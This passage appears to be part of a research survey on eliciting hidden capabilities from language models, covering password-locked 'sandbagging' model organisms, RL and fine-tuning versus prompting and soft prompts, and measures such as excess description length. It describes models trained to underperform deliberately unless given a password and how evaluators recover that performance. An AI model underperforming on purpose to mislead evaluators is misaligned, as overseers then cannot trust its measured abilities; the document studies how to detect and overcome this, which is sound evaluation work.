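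A simplified calculation shows why this can work from a poor start. Suppose 1% of the model's answers are right. A round then produces about six correct answers, and randomly chosen wrong ones fill the other 58 places in the training set, so about 10% of the training examples are correct. If the model imitated them exactly, it would get 10% right in the next round, giving 64 correct answers, enough to fill the whole training set. But if the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, the chance of even one correct answer in all 32,000 attempts is about 3%.

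Expert iteration and repeated rounds of DPO each recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. DPO compares a right answer with a wrong one and makes the right one more likely. Results were worse in mathematics, where Pythia-1B was so weak that a model imitating it rarely found good solutions. When the researchers locked models to produce tokens from a fixed random distribution, reinforcement learning could not recover the performance. Training the model on a few demonstrations from the somewhat better Pythia-7B before reinforcement learning helped a great deal.

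Roger and Greenblatt, two of the researchers, wrote in an Alignment Forum summary that reinforcement learning fails only if the starting model is really bad. Ordinary models can easily be that bad on hard problems. *POPE* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it mostly could not solve, and even after many steps the model earned any reward on only about 6% of them. Two standard methods for increasing exploration did little better.

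Researchers disagree about whether training on easier problems helps a model learn harder ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a graph-search task on which the starting model never produced a correct answer. Rewards for partial progress and incentives for varied answers failed, but adding easier examples eventually allowed the model to solve the original task. *POPE*, however, reports that mixing easy and hard problems can cause interference, where strategies learned on the easy problems do not guide learning on the hard ones. Easier examples may have helped on the graph task because it is artificial and its easy and hard versions have the same structure.

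Prompting may help with exploration. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) examined problems on which every rollout in a group had failed. Many became solvable when the model sampled with a different strategy, so those earlier failures came from repeating the same approach. The researchers picked the best alternative for each problem in hindsight, but a real search would have to find it. Still, a prompt that raised the success rate from one in a million to one in a hundred would give reinforcement learning successes to reinforce.

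### How locked abilities differ from naturally hidden ones

A password lock added by fine-tuning may be much easier to remove than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model, because fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes that further fine-tuning can undo. To test how much this mattered, Greenblatt and colleagues used transformers with 18 million parameters and a task built from 32 functions, each of which turns four digits into four others. The strong policy applied all the functions correctly, while the weak policy treated 16 of them as if they left the digits unchanged. Some models were trained on the locking data from the start, and others learned to do the task well before being locked. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still only a small number. This suggests that locking a model by fine-tuning makes unlocking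 look somewhat more efficient than it would otherwise be, but this was a toy task, and nobody knows whether the factor would be similar for a large model.

Other differences could matter more. The locked model can use a simple rule, "password or no password", whereas an ordinary model's performance may depend on its context in complicated ways. The locked model was also trained directly on good answers, at least with the password present, so it may take little to make those answers likely again. Its weak behaviour comes from a model that imitated good answers imperfectly, so reinforcement learning has some successes to reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge these differences and caution that their results are weaker evidence about abilities that stay hidden by accident.

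### Prompting a locked model

The founding experiment showed that training can recover performance that default prompting does not bring out. It leaves open how well a prompt search would have done, because Greenblatt and colleagues did not run an automated one or optimize soft prompts. They say their models seem "a poor fit" for evaluating prompt-based methods such as jailbreaks, because they made no special effort to make the locks resist such methods. A reader of the Alignment Forum summary asked whether they had compared training with putting the same number of examples in the prompt, and the paper contains no systematic comparison. Its multiple-choice prompts did include one correctly answered question, but the researchers had trained the model to answer badly after that kind of prompt.

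How well prompt search works on a locked model depends largely on how the lock was designed. If the password is ten random tokens and nothing else opens the lock, a search would face the 10^50 candidates calculated earlier. But some locks are much easier to open. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) locked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with the password "|DEPLOYMENT-7731|". They then inserted the attention data that various strings would have produced, which has the same effect as putting the string in the prompt. "|GALVANIZE-9137|" restored full performance, and the first part of the real password restored some of it. An optimizer would find such a lock easy to open, because many strings work and partial matches also raise the score. The researchers had trained these models only on prompts with the real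 password or with none, which probably explains why the models accepted substitutes.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) repeated the password design on eleven models for multiple-choice questions and on a model that writes code. Its method edits the model's internal activations towards the values they take when the password is present. The method matches fine-tuning at recovering the hidden abilities, but it requires white-box access and a run with the password, so the result doesn't show what someone could recover with prompts alone.

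Several experiments have tested prompts on locked models. Taylor and colleagues tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, and found the results unreliable. The broadly locked Llama gained less than some models with no lock. The narrowly locked one gained 8 points on the hacking challenges, about 60% of the gap to its score with the password but only 20% of the gap to its score after training. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested a password-locked model on hard-to-find software vulnerabilities. It reported 0.7% of them at first, 13.7% with one example in the prompt, 39.2% after ten turns of prompting by another model, and 61.4% after brief training.

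Fine-tuning does not always recover more of a hidden ability than prompting does. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested two password-locked Mistral models in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. Five examples in the prompt brought one model to 57.8% accuracy and the other to 51.4%, while the better of two fine-tuning methods reached only 39.2% and 21.5%. Starting the model's answer for it with words that committed it to answering correctly worked about as well as the examples.

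The same researchers also told four unlocked models to answer badly and then tried to overcome the instruction. An evaluator could just delete such an instruction, so the test is useful only for comparing methods. The table gives accuracy on the multiple-choice exam. For fine-tuning, it shows the better result available for each model. The last column gives the performance gap recovered, calculated with fine-tuning as the reference.

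| Model | Told to answer badly | With five examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning on four demonstrations | Gap recovered by the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 63.6% | 1.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 62.4% | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 74.5% | 0.06 |
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 68.1% | −0.20 |

The high value for Qwen3 partly reflects erratic training. Its fine-tuned accuracy had a standard deviation of 19 points across five runs, and four demonstrations are very few for a multiple-choice task. The low values for Llama and Mistral are also weak evidence about prompt search, because Niyigaba and colleagues used a fixed number of examples and did not optimize the prompt's wording.

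## Does training bring out an ability or teach it?

When fine-tuning raises a model's score and prompting does not, training may have brought out an ability the model already had, or it may have taught a new one. In the first case, a better prompt might also work, so an evaluator would have reason to keep looking for one. If training taught the ability, no reasonable prompt would have revealed it, and the untrained model was as limited as its test results suggested.

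Developers pretrain a base model on general text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The blog post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from Interconnects, describes this later stage as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours that the base model already has. It compares developers to Formula 1 teams, which start the year with a new chassis and engine and then make the car much faster by improving aerodynamics and other systems. Several groups have since tried to measure how far this is true.

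### Training very few parameters

If training only has to steer a model towards an ability it already has, a very small change to the weights might be enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tests this by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters, which is at most one in ten million in a model with a billion weights, recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As more parameters were trained, the share recovered followed a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelling off. This held across task formats, subject areas, model families and model sizes, and for reasoning models.

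Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with an adapter that can have as few as one adjustable number. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model computes with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V describe the most important directions of W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Many weight matrices can share the same v's, so 13 numbers can change weights throughout the model. Training 13 parameters with RL raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%.

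Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at these sizes, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a demonstration contains many details that don't matter for the task, such as the wording of the solution, and supervised training teaches the model to reproduce them all. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt, but that information is about the task. If this explanation is correct, an evaluator who fine-tunes a small adapter on demonstrations and sees little improvement can't conclude that the model lacks the ability.

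The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates how much reasoning the 13 parameters brought out. In a second comparison, which takes its baselines from earlier work, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, 13 parameters bring it to 91.8%, and training all 7.6 billion brings it to 91.7%. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from the prompt, the answer format or some other detail of the first test. The averages over six mathematics benchmarks, which include harder problems, are more informative:

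| Model | Untrained | RL on about 200 parameters | RL on all parameters | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 45.0% (252 parameters) | 48.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 53.2% (196 parameters) | 55.2% | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2% | 43.7% (196 parameters) | 59.5% | 0.29 |

Doubling the mathematics model's trained parameters to 392 raised its share of the gain from RL to 0.70, but with 100,352 it recovered only 0.80. So a few hundred trained parameters can produce most of the gain in some models, though not in all.

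### Larger models need less training

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports the results of fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions became better at predicting text like R1's, as shown by their improved validation loss, but they improved little or got worse at solving problems.

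A rank-1 adapter with 0.03% as many trainable parameters still improved the 32B model substantially, so the larger model's extra trainable weights do not seem to explain the difference. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that when the same model was again trained on R1's solutions, a rank-1 adapter recovered between 73% and 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks.

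There is other evidence that larger models need smaller changes. Morris and colleagues found that the number of trained parameters needed to reach 95% of a model's best performance falls as the model grows. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), a rank-128 adapter recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning in a 7B model but far less of it in a 3B model. One plausible explanation is that larger models have already learned more of what reasoning requires.

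However, the amount of training a model needs also depends on the kind of training. The same 7B model gained almost nothing from training on 29 of R1's solutions, but recovered 87% of the RL gap when RL trained only 196 parameters. RL reinforces solutions that the model itself produces, whereas R1's solutions may be too unlike anything a 7B model would write. An evaluator who had tried only R1's solutions could have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

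*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) shows how an evaluation that uses only prompts can mislead. Some abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models improve, with scores staying near chance and then rising. The researchers tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using either a few worked examples in the prompt or fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at an earlier, weaker stage, and more fine-tuning data moved that point earlier still. A range of models therefore looked incapable when prompted but not when fine-tuned. The study used ordinary prompts, and optimized ones might have narrowed this range.

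### Excess description length

The number of trained parameters is a crude measure of how much a model has learned, because training may use only a fraction of the information that each parameter can hold. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes measuring the information directly. Before the model trains on an example, one records the probability p that it gives to the correct answer. The model's surprise is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if p is a half and 3 bits if p is an eighth. The model then trains on that example and moves on to the next. Once training has finished, one measures its average surprise on new examples, L_test. For n training examples,

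excess description length = (sum of the n recorded surprises) − n × L_test

The sum is the number of bits needed to transmit the training answers to someone who has an identical copy of the model and updates it in the same way. The subtracted term is the number of bits needed to transmit n new answers using the trained model. The difference measures how much the model has learned that helps with new questions.

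If the answers are random, the result is zero. With eight equally likely answers, each one takes 3 bits to encode during training, and each new one still takes 3 bits afterwards. The model may have memorised the training set, but that doesn't help it answer new questions.

Now suppose the model can already apply eight rules for answering, each of which gives a different answer to the first question, and it assigns them equal probability. The correct answer then has a probability of one eighth, so the model's loss on it is 3 bits. That answer also identifies the rule, so the loss on every later answer is zero, and so is L_test. The model has learned 3 bits, however many examples follow, and those 3 bits determine its answers to an unlimited number of questions. This is the paper's model of eliciting an ability.

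For teaching, the paper uses the coupon collector's problem, in which someone draws coupons at random until they have the full set. Suppose a task depends on 100 unrelated facts, each question tests one of them at random, and the model guesses among eight answers until it has seen the relevant fact. The first example costs 3 bits, but the model will still have to guess on 99% of new questions, so L_test is 2.97 and it has learned only 0.03 bits of general use. The two cases then develop very differently:

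| Training examples | Choosing among 8 known rules: total bits | Per example | Learning 100 facts: total bits | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 180 | 3 | 0.02 | 162 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 300 | 0.30 |

The information per example falls from the start when the model only has to choose a rule, but rises until the model has seen most of the facts when it has to learn them. The total information is 100 times as large when the model has to learn the facts.

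*Bits That Count* (2026) looks for these patterns in real language models. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example could often bring out much of its maximum performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

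The strongest evidence comes from changing what a model knows in advance. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* previews experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with operators, reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The pattern also changed from one of teaching to one of eliciting. Whether training teaches an ability or elicits it therefore seems to depend on the model's prior knowledge and not just on the difficulty of the task.

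The measure depends on the training algorithm, because a badly chosen learning rate makes a model learn more slowly and changes the recorded surprises. Learning the answer format can also disguise a new ability, since the model picks up the format quickly and the information per example falls at the start. The paper therefore recommends scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. The analysis covers supervised fine-tuning, and applying it to RL would take further work. Computing the measure also requires fine-tuning access, so an evaluator restricted to prompts can't use it.

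### Can reinforcement learning extend a model's reach?

For RL, researchers have mostly asked whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model never solves. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts. RL raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. The trained model is much more reliable on average, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model would usually solve within 256 attempts.

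Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but do not give it new ways of reasoning.

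With hundreds of attempts, a model could reach some correct numerical answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The programming results were similar, and a full set of unit tests is very hard to pass by guessing. The researchers gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, so those models might have done better still with better prompts.

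Their evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning is more limited. They found that the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more likely answers. But they tested only two problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, with 16 solutions from each model per problem.

By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues plotted. An evaluator who fine-tunes on a stronger model's demonstrations may therefore be teaching new abilities as well as eliciting existing ones, and a prompt search on the base model might be unable to find the new ones.

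Other researchers have disputed the conclusion about RL. Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL expands what models can reason about. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued that models learn new skills in RL by composing old ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum that moves from easier problems to harder ones. The graph-search experiment by Prakash and Buvanesh, in which adding easier examples helped, gives this view some support.

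Even if RL creates new combinations of old skills, prompts might elicit some of them, just as a prefix got Petrov and colleagues' toy model to sort digits and then add one.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison on 120 AIME problems with newer models. Their method RL-REPLACE lets the base model write the solution but checks at every step which token each model considers most likely. Where the two differ, it uses the RL model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B:

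| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model | RL-REPLACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

As in the earlier study, the base model caught up with the trained one given enough attempts. But combining the two solved more problems than the RL-trained model at k = 256, and probably more than the base model, although the confidence interval for that difference just includes zero. RL had apparently taught the model some useful choices that didn't show in its pass@256 because its answers had become less varied. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove RL created solutions the base model couldn't reach, since a finite number of attempts can't reveal everything a model might produce.

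On this evidence, much of the gain from short RL runs is in reliability. The experiments do not cover the much larger runs at leading companies, so this conclusion should not be extended to them. Pass@k is also a generous standard, because with enough attempts even random tokens would form a correct solution. A problem that a model solves once in 256 attempts is within its reach if a program can easily check the answers, but much less so if someone has to test each one in a laboratory.

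### From a few bits to a prompt

Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold about as many bits as 13 tokens of text, but, as with the larger updates, this doesn't mean that some 13-token prompt would have the same effect. A small update can also teach a new ability, so its size doesn't show that the ability was already there. The toy model, for example, could not count before it learned to count digits from a rank-1 adapter.

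Even where a suitable prompt exists, it may be much harder to find than a training update, as the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate. So we need direct evidence before we can infer from a small update that there is a usable prompt. The most favourable evidence comes from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026).

In one experiment, base models wrote answers whose first two tokens were fixed in advance. When Olmo-3-7B had to begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 42% to 78%. The version trained with reinforcement learning (RL) scored 75%, so the two tokens produced about 109% of the gain from RL training. On Qwen3-14B, beginning with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, close to the level of its RL-trained version, but did not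 help with programming.

The researchers found such an opening without using the correct answers. They listed the 20 openings that the model was most likely to produce itself, sampled 16 answers with each opening on each of 30 problems (9,600 answers in total), and chose the opening for which the final answers agreed most. For Olmo, the chosen opening scored within 1.1 percentage points of the best of 500 tested. RL had made the same openings more common, raising the probability of Olmo's from 0.14 to 0.65.

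These openings work because of the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the later part of Olmo's pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated this stage of training on a smaller scale. Beginning the answer with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. A similar edit to the data made "Think duck duck goose" work about as well as "Think step by step" as an instruction in the prompt. An effective prompt doesn't have to make sense to a person, so an evaluator who writes prompts by hand could easily miss it.

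An automated search could also miss an opening that works. After the replacement, "Okay" still worked as an opening and gave 38.3%, probably because the model had learned the association even earlier. But the probability of "Okay" at that point in the answer had fallen to about 5 in 10 million, so a search that considers only likely openings would not have tried it.

Zhang and colleagues got much less from a fixed opening. Making Qwen3-4B begin with "Alright" raised its pass@1 on AIME from 10.0% to 13.2%, which was 35% of the gain from RL. Also using the RL model's later choices raised the share to about 90%. Simple rules could not replace those choices. The RL model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain points reduced its accuracy to 4.5%, apparently because the word interrupted reasoning that was going well. A longer prompt might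 influence when the model checks its work without forcing particular words, but Zhang and colleagues did not look for one.

Wang and colleagues' opening also brought Qwen3-14B to the level of its RL-trained version on AIME 2024, so harder problems don't fully explain why the two studies differ. Wang and colleagues used a larger model that could write answers almost four times as long, and they trained the RL version on an easier set of problems, which may have limited how well it could perform. The share of RL's gain that a short cue recovers therefore depends partly on how good the RL run was.

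*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts and training on a common scale of bits. The researchers looked for the shortest program that gets a model to a given score, where the program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of an adapter. With a program of 4,358 bits, Olmo3-32B scored 72.2% on GSM8K, whereas none of the base models they tested scored above 29.6% without help. That many bits could hold about 262 tokens of uncompressed text.

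But prompts gave the best results only among the very shortest programs, and their gains were modest. When programs could be somewhat longer, using the bits for training examples worked better, and the highest scores required adapters. This is evidence against a simple conversion between bits of training and bits of prompt. It does not show the limit of prompting, because the researchers built their prompts from worked examples and explanations of the task and did not search automatically for better ones.

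The base version of Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, but after post-training, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. This is partly because post-training had included GSM8K's training problems. Evaluators usually test post-trained models, so prompting may match fine-tuning more closely than these experiments on base models suggest, at least for tasks that resemble what the developer trained on. For a dangerous task that the developer deliberately left out of post-training, a model may need many more bits, as the base model did on GSM8K.

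## How much soft prompts recover

Finding a good text prompt usually takes trial and error, whereas gradient descent can adjust the vectors of a soft prompt directly. Soft prompts can therefore show how well prompting could work with a much better search method. If a well-trained soft prompt falls short of fine-tuning, a text prompt of the same length should do no better.

### How to train a soft prompt

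An evaluator chooses the number of vectors, gives them starting values and collects examples of the desired behaviour. Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors to make the desired answers more probable or, as in RL, to raise a reward.

The vectors can start as random numbers or as the embeddings of words. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes starting from a whole text prompt by looking up the embedding of each token and training from there. Since any text can be converted this way, a soft prompt should be at least as strong as text of the same length. For example, every 20-token text is one possible setting of 20 vectors, so the best setting must do at least as well as the best 20-token text on the same examples. This argument does not cover longer texts, and training may fail to find the best setting or may find one that works badly on new questions. In *The Geometry of Prompting*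 (2025), soft prompts consistently beat worked examples on three tasks.

The method requires white-box access. Nordby counts this as a safety advantage, since the method is of little use to an attacker who can only send text. But the requirement also rules out most outside evaluators. Anyone who can train a soft prompt could probably train an adapter instead, but Nordby prefers soft prompts because changing the weights might add an ability the original model lacked.

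### Larger models and harder tasks

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced this form of soft prompt. It compared soft prompts with full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, using five sizes of Google's T5 model. Soft prompts did worse than fine-tuning on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models got larger and disappeared at 11 billion parameters. At that size, even a soft prompt made of a single vector worked well. A soft-prompted T5 also beat GPT-3 when GPT-3 was given worked examples in a text prompt, although GPT-3 was over 220 times larger.

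Results on multi-step reasoning are less encouraging than those on the SuperGLUE tasks, which mostly need short answers. *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption* (2025) found that ordinary soft prompts helped little on multi-step problems and sometimes made answers worse. They tended to do harm when later reasoning steps depended heavily on the soft prompt instead of on the question and the earlier steps. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) describes soft prompts as generally less effective on larger models, the opposite of what Lester and colleagues found. In one of its comparisons on GSM8K, an ordinary soft prompt scored 14.2% and one trained with the paper's improved method scored 20.5%, so the lower score was partly a failure of training.

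*ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) trained soft prompts of up to 1,024 vectors on worked solutions and also got only modest gains in reasoning. Prefix-tuning, which trains separate vectors for every layer, did much better. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a trained prefix brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 41.9%, higher than either a low-rank adapter (LoRA) or full fine-tuning achieved. The LoRA adapters changed only part of the attention mechanism, so stronger ones might have done better.

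This result doesn't show what a prompt could do, because a trained prefix can contain internal vectors that no input would produce. Nordby excludes prefix-tuning from evaluations for that reason. The result does suggest that soft prompts do poorly partly because the input layer is a bottleneck, and not only because the weights are fixed. Another possible disadvantage of both soft prompts and prefixes, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), is that neither directly changes the feed-forward layers, where many researchers think models store facts.

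### Soft prompts compared with adapters

The most useful comparison is in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues, 2026). The paper is mainly about optimizing an image instead of a prompt, but Chudoba and colleagues also trained soft prompts of 64 to 81 vectors and LoRA adapters with the same RL objective. They used four models of 0.8 to 2 billion parameters and five tasks. The soft prompt beat the adapter in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and took about a quarter to half as long to train.

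The table shows the two Qwen3.5 models on bAbI (simple logical inference), DROP (reading comprehension with counting and arithmetic) and ToolMind (writing correct calls to software tools). The last column shows the performance gap recovered, with the adapter as the reference.

| Model and task | Baseline | Soft prompt | LoRA | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, bAbI | 23.2% | about 44% | 47.7% | 0.85 |
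| 0.8B, DROP | 33.9% | 54.6% | 51.1% | 1.20 |
| 0.8B, ToolMind | 51.8% | 98.3% | 86.3% | 1.35 |
| 2B, bAbI | 55.2% | 48.1% | 64.2% | −0.79 |
| 2B, DROP | 63.2% | 67.1% | 67.2% | 0.98 |
| 2B, ToolMind | 78.3% | 90.8% | 87.4% | 1.37 |

The 44% figure is calculated from the soft prompt's average over all five tasks. On the other two tasks, both sets of mathematics word problems, LoRA gained less than three points or lost accuracy, so the ratio is mostly noise. On bAbI, the soft prompt lowered the 2B model's score by 7 points, while the LoRA adapter raised it by 9. An evaluator who had tried only the soft prompt might have wrongly concluded that the model could not score higher.

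With the two other models, much of the apparent gain came from the answer format. LFM2-VL-1.6B scored 21.0% on GSM8K without training, 64.7% with a soft prompt and 60.5% with LoRA, but the scoring rule required answers in a particular form. When Chudoba and colleagues instead accepted the last number in the output, the three scores became 63.5%, 64.6% and 64.5%, which reduced the soft prompt's gain from 44 points to one. Qwen2-VL-2B still improved with training under the looser rule. Its soft prompt recovered 0.90 of LoRA's gain on GSM8K but only 0.31 on SVAMP, the other set of word problems.

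The adapters may also have been badly trained. They had rank 8, a low learning rate and about 500 training examples, and these settings were not tuned for each task. On ToolMind, LFM2-VL-1.6B reached only 15.7% with LoRA but 94.2% with a soft prompt. The ratio of 9.5 mainly shows that the adapter failed to learn the task.

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of adapter can matter. It compared more than a dozen ways of training a small part of a model with RL. The untrained model averaged 40.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after standard LoRA, 44.9% after full training and 46.6% after training with a LoRA variant called DoRA. The paper did not test soft prompts, but one that scored 42.5% would have recovered all of LoRA's gain and only a third of DoRA's.

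A test on images gave a similarly close result. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), an 8B model learned to detect objects from ten examples of each kind. It scored 14.7 on the standard accuracy measure with a soft prompt and 14.2 with the best of six LoRA ranks. But the researchers used the test data to choose where to put the soft prompt, which could explain the half-point lead.

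In *Robust Soft Skill Adaptation via Behavioral Localization in Tool-Using Agents*, Jiang and Wang (2026) tried to replace an agent's long text instructions for editing spreadsheets with a soft prompt of eight vectors. The agent, a frozen 35B model, completed 34.6% of tasks without instructions and 42.1% with the text. With a soft prompt trained to imitate whole successful attempts, as in *SoftSkill* (2026), it completed only 30.4%. Training the prompt mainly on the 10% of positions where the text had made the successful action more likely and most changed the model's predictions raised this to 36.8%. The best shared prompt, which learned from the agent's own attempts, reached 38.2%, recovering 48% of the gain from the text.

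This is consistent with the argument that soft prompts are at least as strong as text of equal length, because the text was much longer than the soft prompt's eight tokens. It also shows that imitating every detail of a demonstration can waste a small soft prompt's capacity, as Morris and colleagues suggested for small adapters. Jiang and Wang did not fine-tune the agent, so we can't tell from their results how much of fine-tuning's gain a soft prompt would recover.

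### Counting vectors as a measure of distance

Nordby uses soft prompts for a different purpose, to measure how much prompting a behaviour needs. Let L(n) be the model's loss on a task with a trained soft prompt of n vectors. For a chosen threshold T and a small amount ε,

conditional distance = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

conditional saturation = the smallest n for which L(n) − L(n + 1) ≤ ε

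The first measure of distance is the number of vectors needed to reach a given performance, and the second is the number beyond which another vector hardly helps. The paper's formula for the second has the losses reversed, so as printed it would count every improvement as saturation. Nordby takes a short distance as a sign that the behaviour comes naturally to the model. If no number of vectors is enough, it may be that no input can produce the behaviour. Few of the tasks had an obvious performance threshold, so the experiments mostly looked for saturation.

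Most of them used Pythia, a family of open research models, in sizes of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 3 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 1 to about 37%. These are the results for the 70M model:

| Task | No prompt | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
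|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a one-token string | 19.1 | 1.81 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 13.3 | 6.42 | 2.37 | 1.16 | 0.005 |
| Predict the token eight places ahead | 27.8 | 21.2 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 9.75 |
| Find a path through a grid | 4.00 | 1.15 | 0.761 | 0.678 | 0.638 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| Predict text like its training data | 3.41 | 3.43 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.41 |

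The last row is a control. Pretraining had already optimized the model for this task, so a large improvement would have suggested that it was not predicting as well as it could. For repetition, by contrast, a few vectors are enough. The high starting loss doesn't show that repetition was hard for the model, because without the prompt nothing specified which string to repeat.

The size of an improvement can mislead, as it does when models predict the token eight places ahead. The loss fell by 18, but guessing evenly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Even with 64 vectors, the 70M model did only slightly better than even guessing. The 410M model reached a loss of 7.10, but its sample predictions showed no obvious pattern. Nordby suggests that the prompt may simply have pushed it towards common tokens.

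In pathfinding, the model had to write a sequence of moves from one square to another on an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles. With one vector, the 70M model learned the format, but its moves were largely unrelated to the board. With 64 vectors, the 410M model produced a perfect answer in one sample but labeled a solvable board unsolvable in another.

### Why lower loss in chess is not chess ability

For chess, Nordby trained longer prompts on games from the website Lichess, with moves written as pairs of squares such as "e2e4". The 70M model's loss fell to 0.994 with 512 vectors and stayed there with 1,024, which means that its typical probability for the correct next token rose from 5% to 37%. The 160M model's loss fell from 2.40 to 0.910 with 1,024 vectors. Even the best-scoring model still struggled to produce valid moves.

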